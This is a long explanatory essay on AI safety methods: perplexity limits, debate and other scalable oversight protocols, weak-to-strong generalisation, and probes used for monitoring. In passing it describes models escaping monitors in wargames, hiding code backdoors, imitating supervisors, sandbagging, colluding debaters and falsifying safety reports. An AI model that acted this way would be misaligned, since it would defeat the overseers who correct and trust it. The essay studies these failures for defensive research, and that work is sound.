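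Comparisons between companies are also tricky. If one model splits a text into twice as many tokens as another and predicts the whole text equally well, its log-perplexity per token is half the other's. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard.

A fairer comparison would still not show what people can check, because perplexity depends only on a model and a text. It stays the same if a company doubles its reviewing staff, gives them better tools or asks them to check ten times as much work. There is some reason to expect a connection with monitorability because, as Pachocki observed in September, better pretraining makes models smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. But a developer would have to measure that connection. It could,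 for example, record reviewers' catch rates and its monitors' success at each level of perplexity, and set a limit well short of the point where either becomes unacceptable. When a model reached that limit, the developer would stop and test it, then use the results to decide whether to continue.

### How a stated limit can fail

A developer may pass its limit without noticing. OpenAI scored 13 models on code from its own codebase. From those scores, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a year's worth of the earlier progress takes about seven weeks. The test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. If the acceleration is real, a developer that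 tests its reviewers once a year could go from safely below the limit to well beyond it between two tests. Testing only before a public release would also be too late, since companies use new models internally first. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent serious incidents involved models that had not been publicly released.

Developers can also spoil an indicator by training against it, deliberately or not. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a new training objective or a new way of splitting text into tokens was an evasion or a real improvement.

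Written reasoning is vulnerable for a different reason. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it can learn to write reasoning that looks good and behave as before. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the reasoning itself, and Pachocki says it hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users partly to protect it from this training pressure. Similarly, a team could cram or rehearse for a comprehension audit, so the auditors give short notice and depart from their prepared questions. In each case, a developer is safer if it keeps the indicator out of training and compares it with another that would not fail in the same way.

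The most tempting failure is to rewrite the threshold after reaching it, when a developer has an expensive new model and competitors close behind. Bodkin and colleagues expect the same pressure to weaken comprehension audits unless outside rules bind every company. A limit based on what people can check should move when they get better at checking, so Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* by dismissing OpenAI's evolving limits as a fancy way of saying that there are none. But OpenAI would also let limits loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and confidence can grow without better evidence.

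Loosening a limit can also increase capabilities more than the change in the limit suggests. Larsen and colleagues explain that while a perplexity limit holds, companies can keep discovering better training algorithms without fully using them. If the limit rises, or one company breaks it, those algorithms could bring capabilities close to where they would have been without the limit. Reviewers would then face a much stronger model than the last one they were tested on. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that further training of existing base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher without crossing the limit. They still favour a perplexity limit, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later, but they would much prefer one that also restricted algorithmic progress.

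A plan can make its thresholds harder to rewrite later by stating in advance who may change them and on what evidence, and by keeping the old threshold in force until that evidence exists. For a limit on human evaluation, the natural evidence is a new test of whether reviewers catch errors planted by someone outside the team that wants to proceed. If reviewers catch too few at the new level of capability, the threshold should stay where it is, even if the developer has become more confident.

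## Scalable oversight: debate and task decomposition

When reviewers start to miss too many of a model's errors, a developer can try to make the reviewers better at finding them. Scalable oversight covers methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, usually with help from AI. Recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate, three of the best-known proposals, date from 2018. Each breaks a question that is too hard for people to judge directly into smaller questions they can judge.

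### Splitting up the work

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A developer first uses ordinary human feedback to train an assistant on tasks that people can judge. The assistant then helps people judge a more capable system, which helps them judge the next one, and so on. Suppose the developer wants to train a model to write fantasy novels. Reading a novel for every training judgement would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

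The procedure works only if judging a result stays easier than producing it at every level, and if the list of things to judge is complete. If nobody assesses whether the plot makes sense, training can push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next system.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which applies a similar idea to producing answers. A person splits a hard question into sub-questions, gives them to copies of the current model and combines the replies into an answer. The developer trains the model to give that answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model. As long as a person with several copies does better than one copy alone, the model can keep learning from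 the combined answers.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. One was to follow a chain of up to 64 links, which a person could split by asking where the first 32 links lead and then where the next 32 lead from there. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real problems this way.

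### How a debate works

In debate, the AI systems pick out the part of the question that the judge should look at. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debates.

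"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to add that would change the judge's mind. The debaters have narrowed the choice to a few facts, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali.

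Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A liar must defend whichever point the opponent attacks, often with more false statements that have to be consistent, while an honest debater needs to expose only one of them. Irving and colleagues tried debate informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. If the honest debater points out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest debater can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they did not run a formal test with people.

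"AI safety via debate" reports a test in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole digit, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name a particular wrong digit at the start, which kept it from changing its answer during the debate. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The test favoured the honest side in one respect, because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what they showed.

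### What the 2018 theorem promises

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, and theorists generally treat such algorithms as practical. A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one system proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle NP. If two systems debate optimally for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

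The reason is that a debate has the same logical form as these problems. Let q be the question and H the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice can win against any opponent if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement (x₀) such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge sides with her. Any PSPACE problem can take this form.

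Counting prime numbers shows why this saves so much work. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then give a count for each half, so she claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second half has only two and challenges that claim. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second number. Two more splits force Alice to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

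The theorem guarantees that each PSPACE problem has a suitable judging program, but people may not be good enough substitutes for that program, so the theorem doesn't establish that they can judge debates about alignment. Irving and colleagues worry, for instance, that judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A judge who agrees with Alice's false opening might reject every step of Bob's correct reply. The theorem also assumes that debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for what real systems might do.

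In the prime example, Bob could always challenge the false claim because he knew how many primes each half contained. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which part is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They countered several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. To deal with ambiguous statements, for example, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since. But they had no fix for a tactic they call the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find.

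Suppose N is a 600-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, know from a quick test that N is not prime, but finding its factors would take an ordinary computer far too long by any publicly known method. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten and he has to guess again. After three rounds, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time, and about 300 rounds remain. The debate therefore almost always ends on a true statement by Alice, even though her original claim was false.

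Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but doubt that it would fool anyone, since Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They found physics more worrying. A debater with a wrong answer can pick a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

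Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments could be just as long. One had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano did not measure how often the tactic won, but the fact that debaters can use it is enough to undermine the hope behind the 2018 theorem. They concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or so robust that it would take many errors to make it wrong. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer.

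### Two protocols that make lying harder

One solution, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to have Alice write out her full reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob searches it for a mistake, and the human judge looks only at the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. A model could therefore learn to draft long contracts while people judged only a few sentences of each.

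This stops the trick with N, because Alice could never finish writing out the check of every possible factor. But some honest arguments are also too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form that an AI system can check but impossibly long in a form that people can check. For example, if the length of the human version were the cube of the AI version's, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

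*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other direction. How much she gains or loses depends on the size of the error.

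With N, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't tell which range has the factor either. Suppose Alice picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and the truth then comes out. Nine times in ten the range has no factor and Alice gains 0.1, but one time in ten it has one and Alice loses 0.9. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Obfuscation no longer pays, because Alice has to know where Bob is wrong in order to profit.

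A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument, by casting a little doubt on each of its many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice wins to stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A majority still supports the drug unless at least a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. In a proof where all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could mean as much as a 100% chance that the proof fails.

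The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it cautious, but a developer could find that it fails to confirm many of a model's correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use proof-checking software for mathematical claims and reserve debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee also requires that Alice be able to answer every sub-claim in an honest argument correctly, and that training bring both systems close to their best strategies. Even then, the result holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's work is meant to be comparable to Alice's, but the bound in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless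 each split has only a few parts. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the 2026 revision corrects. The work is theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave tests with language models to others.

### How well weaker overseers do

In several studies from 2023 and 2024, people or language models judged debates, sometimes about a text the judge could not read. These studies gave some encouraging signs that debate makes judges more accurate, but they compared only a few models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success changes as the system it oversees becomes more capable.

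In the experiments, language models played four games, each between an overseer and an adversary. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a flaw in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the overseer looks for anything suspicious. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a third narrates the consequences over five simulated months.

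Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. In each game, a model got one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

As with reward-model scores, only the difference between two Elo scores matters. An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role rose with general capability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general capability score were 400 points higher than the overseer's. For these estimates, they assumed the overseer would use the best number of intermediate steps.

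| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden adversary | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot the hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. Random play almost never wins the other games, so success rates of 9% to 14% show some skill, though far too little to rely on. All four estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

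The fitted lines are a little more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general capability improved the overseers more than the adversaries. In Debate, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the adversaries more. More capable adversaries won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. Developers might therefore benefit from looking for tasks where extra capability helps overseers more than adversaries.

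These numbers are not forecasts for real systems, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the adversaries were instructed to deceive. Playing an escaping AI in a story is also very different from escaping, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports better results from a more recent experiment with a different method. Weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent by penalising actions they flagged as concerning.

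### Chains of overseers

If an overseer can't manage a large gap, a developer might cross it in smaller steps. In nested oversight, people or a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger system. If that succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability

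0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The chance that every step succeeds is below one half after 14 steps. For a 95% chance of completing ten steps, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Dividing a capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier to oversee, but every step must succeed. Engels and colleagues use a model that can be applied to an example. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an equally capable adversary, skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Oversight then succeeds about 9% of the time in one step, 25% in two, 33% in four and 27% in eight, so even the best chain fails about two times in three. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable adversary, a single step would be best. Splitting the gap therefore helps only when the task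 already favours the overseer.

The multiplication treats every failure as final, but people can stop and retry a step if they notice that it has failed, so unnoticed failures matter most. The 95% for each step must also be its chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. A developer can't get that figure by testing each pair of systems separately alone, because a flaw in one overseer may carry over into the systems it helps to train. Leike and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018 and suggested training some systems to find and counteract such mistakes. If that worked, errors might shrink along the chain.

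### What a plan would have to assume

Debate has little public record of real use. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. Companies may use them without saying so, but a plan that relies on debate needs evidence from debate itself.

The plan would have to assume that judges are usually right about the small questions that debates end on. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols rely on one person to judge each question clearly and correctly. In alignment research, some of these questions remain hard, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one. Splitting up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment. Where judges share a bias, training could teach debaters to steer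 towards the questions that judges get wrong. Someone must also combine the verdicts, which is difficult when they rest on overlapping evidence.

Another assumption is that the model's knowledge can be put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained from seeing patterns in a lot of data. A physicist who has solved thousands of problems may rightly be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write a justification that a layperson could check. Debate is poorly suited to that kind of knowledge, and a superhuman system might have a great deal of it.

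The debaters must also compete with each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case Bob's silence would no longer be evidence that Alice is right. Even if the debaters compete, Irving and colleagues expect developers to need other methods as well, because debate isn't designed to keep a system well behaved in situations unlike its training.

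These assumptions are more reasonable for some tasks than for others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a program. The debate narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of that library is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program. It is much less clear what simple question could settle a debate about whether a model is scheming.

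## Training on checkable tasks and relying on generalisation

A debate has to end on a question that a person can settle. Where nobody can find such a question, a developer might instead train a model on work that people can check and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to work that they can't. Models routinely generalise to requests they weren't trained on, but people can usually check the results.

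Researchers study two versions of this idea. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels examples of the task the developer cares about and gets some of them wrong. The developer hopes that the stronger model, called the student, will be more accurate than its labels. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are right but cover only easier tasks. Suppose a developer wants a model to spot sabotage in huge programs. In weak-to-strong training, engineers would judge huge programs as best they could, whereas in easy-to-hard training they would judge only short programs that they fully understood.

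### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor so that they could measure the result. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. To see how well the large model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers, and they call that copy's score the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

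PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is

(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

A student with a PGR of 0 does no better than its supervisor, and a student with a PGR of 1 does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. In this example, even a student with a PGR of 1 would get a fifth of its answers wrong.

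Calculating a PGR requires ground truth, both to train the comparison copy and to mark all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they won't have it for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate, which is the work a developer would need the method for. A developer can therefore report a PGR only for tasks on which it could have used correct labels, and must then argue that the result will hold for tasks without such labels.

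### OpenAI's experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues, who were on OpenAI's Superalignment team, used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling for ChatGPT.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling they usually recovered about 10%, which is the most worrying result for a safety plan because RLHF depends on the reward model.

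The team improved some of these figures by letting the student trust itself. In ordinary training, the target for each question is the supervisor's label. In the modified version it is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own verdict, rose to 0.75. If the supervisor gives a statement a 90% chance of being true and the student judges it false, which counts as 0, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23, so training lets the student keep its own view. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the technique raised median recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, it used the knowledge that half of the answers in each dataset were "yes", and a developer looking for rare sabotage wouldn't know what proportion of cases were sabotage. The team also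 tried a chain of intermediate models, which helped on chess, made little difference on language questions and didn't help with reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. Their models' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions, but nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future model to train on. They partly addressed this by testing image models pretrained without labels, which still outperformed the older classifier that supervised them. They did not test training another model to score highly with a weakly supervised reward model. Such training could expose every error remaining in the reward model.

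Later work has found the same effect in reasoning tasks, but *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97 with the same small models, though one of the agents' best ideas brought no clear gain on a production model.

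### From easy tasks to hard ones

Training the student on easy tasks with correct labels avoids teaching it its supervisor's mistakes, but it may not learn enough from these tasks. In the OpenAI experiments, training on easy chess puzzles did not improve models' performance on hard ones. Other researchers, however, reported in 2024 that easy examples were almost as useful as hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how well training at one level of difficulty carries over to others. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training carried over best to neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before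 training. The seven models they trained were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned only by copying correct answers, so larger models trained in other ways might do better.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little to do with how hard the tasks were for models. A developer that chooses training tasks because people can check them therefore can't assume that, for the model, they are close to the tasks it worries about.

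The hard tasks may also be of a different kind from the training tasks. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most training methods helped models with longer versions of practised problems, but that transfer was harder when a problem came in another form. In *MetaLint* (2025), a model practised applying coding rules that a program can check and then did better on rules that are harder to check. When the researchers replaced each rule in the training instructions with a general request to find quality problems, the model scored zero on the hard rules. Developers have no rule for honesty as precise as these coding rules.

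In one case, training generalised to a much less similar task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while the model processed true and false statements about which of two numbers was larger. They then used the classifier to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Given one of each, it picked out the malicious sequence 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one.

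### Imitating the supervisor

A student that does well on everything people can check may have learned to give right answers or to give answers its supervisor would approve of. Both lead to the same answers when the supervisor is right.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, made this problem precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show. Sometimes the model can tell that somebody has tampered with a camera even though the video looks fine to a person. A developer wants to ask the model whether a diamond is still in its vault, and trains it on cases where people know the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two things the model might learn. In "direct translation", it reports what it knows about the diamond. As a "human simulator", it reports what a person watching the video would conclude. A model that learned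 either one would answer every training question correctly, but if a thief took the diamond and doctored the video, only a model that learned direct translation would report that the diamond is gone.

Training on flawed labels favours the simulator. If reviewers mislabel 50 of 1,000 examples in a predictable way, an honest model disagrees with 50 labels and a perfect simulator disagrees with none. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this in practice. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first, then got worse as they picked up their supervisors' errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

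ARC offered prizes for ways to rule out the simulator, and its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the proposals. One proposal was to reward answers that vary more with the model's internal state, since a simulator would ignore much of the information in it. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among accounts that fit the video, so its answers would vary more without becoming more honest.

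*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a shortcut that fits its training data but fails elsewhere, even when it could have represented the correct rule, because the shortcut is simpler. Canavan and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels. They gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training, but a reviewer's likely approval could be just as distracting a feature there.

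### The case that good behaviour is easy to elicit

Burns and colleagues were optimistic because a model that can write complicated code can probably also detect whether the code does what the user asked. Flawed labels might then be enough, since the supervisor only has to indicate that good work is the goal, not teach the model what good work is.

Some of their results fit this account. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The team also used a simple classifier to read correct answers from a model's internal activity, and it got 72% right. Training the model on the weak supervisor's flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read. A classifier of the same kind then got 78% right, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct answers.

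If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, the effect should depend on pretraining, and it does. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of saved versions of two families of language models and found that students beat their supervisors only once pretraining had gone far enough. They also analysed a simplified model mathematically. Let d be the student's distance from the truth, μ the strength with which correct labels would draw it closer, and φ a bound on the supervisor's bias. Once pretraining has brought the student near enough to the truth, the net pull towards it is at least

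μd² − φd

This is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. Once d is no greater than φ/μ, more training is not guaranteed to help, and only a less biased supervisor can lower that limit. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) likewise proves, for small two-layer networks, that weak labels can draw out what a student partly learned in pretraining. But the proof assumes that the supervisor has already learned roughly the right thing, which a developer would doubt on a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

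Models can sometimes be trained without human labels. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. On a task at which pretrained models far outperform people, it reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels, while the researchers put human accuracy at 60%. But the method did no better than guessing on a task where the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. It is an open question whether models already have the concept of "safe" that people intend, which this method would need, and the answer may differ between models.

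A student can also outperform its supervisor without grasping what the supervisor meant. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of questions at random, a student that looks for patterns will find none in the errors and may be right almost every time. If the supervisor always fails on the same kind of question, the student can learn to make the same errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the general claim that students inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. Reviewers' errors on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are systematic by definition, and a model trained on much of what people have written is well placed to represent them. The small supervisors in most experiments may have been unusually hard to imitate, as Burns and colleagues warned.

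### Telling the two apart

More pretraining can't settle which account is right, because it improves both a model's knowledge and its ability to predict what people will say. The two accounts differ on what a student will do when its supervisor is reliably wrong and somebody else knows the right answer. A developer could train a student on the judgements of hurried reviewers, then test it only on the questions they tend to get wrong. Correct answers would support the optimistic account, while repeating the reviewers' mistakes would show that the student is imitating them. The developer should then repeat the test with students that are better at predicting the reviewers, since future models will be. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised less well when the errors were easier to imitate, though the modified training target could still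 help.

A cleverer simulator, one that gives the answer a careful expert would approve, could still pass this test. To detect it, the developer needs questions that experts got wrong at the time of training and that later evidence settled.

A scheming model could also pass by doing honest work only when it expects its work to be checked. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that weak supervision can restore the performance of models trained to underperform deliberately, but only if the models cannot distinguish training from real use.

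### What a plan would need

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways a developer can justify relying on generalisation: a theory good enough to predict when training on one task will carry over to another, or an independent way to evaluate the hard task. They give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a better one. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training may teach nothing useful, and nobody would find out without a way to judge the new test. They also reject the common argument that models' skill at fuzzy tasks such as writing shows that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually cover the rest. People can judge writing, so developers could train for it directly.

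Current theories of why students beat their supervisors are far from sufficient for a safety plan. They mostly describe simplified models, and they offer several explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, tighter constraints on the student and stopping training early. A sufficient theory should predict how well a given student will do on a new task with a given supervisor, and its predictions should hold on tasks that weren't used to develop it. It should at least explain why OpenAI's students recovered half the gap on language questions but only a tenth on reward modelling.

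An independent check might come from debate, or from experts who spend weeks on a single answer. Such checks would be too slow for training, but a developer could train on labels that are easy to obtain and use the slower check on a random sample of the hard work. The plan would then be only as reliable as that check.

The plan should name the tasks the developer will train on and the tasks it expects that training to generalise to. It should also report the widest gap between the two over which generalisation has succeeded in tests, and how the model behaved where its supervisors were wrong. If the developer has neither a tested theory of generalisation nor an independent check, it does not yet have a method for aligning the model on tasks beyond that gap.

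## Interpretability and monitoring a model's reasoning

Debate and generalisation both depend on someone eventually judging an answer. A developer could instead look for evidence of how the model produced it. An honest safety report and a falsified one may look the same to a reviewer, but a model that knowingly falsifies a report has to work out what to hide. Developers can look for traces of this in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and interpretability researchers study the model's internal calculations, where it may also leave traces.

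### Probes, features and circuits

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. To build a probe for deception, researchers record a model's activations while it gives honest and deceptive answers. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that the score

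w · h + b

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones, where h is the list of activations. Probes are cheap to run because the model computes its activations anyway. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), they are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewing model, an investigative agent and, finally, people. A probe needs that backup. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

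A probe finds only what researchers built it to find. To see what else a model represents, they can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

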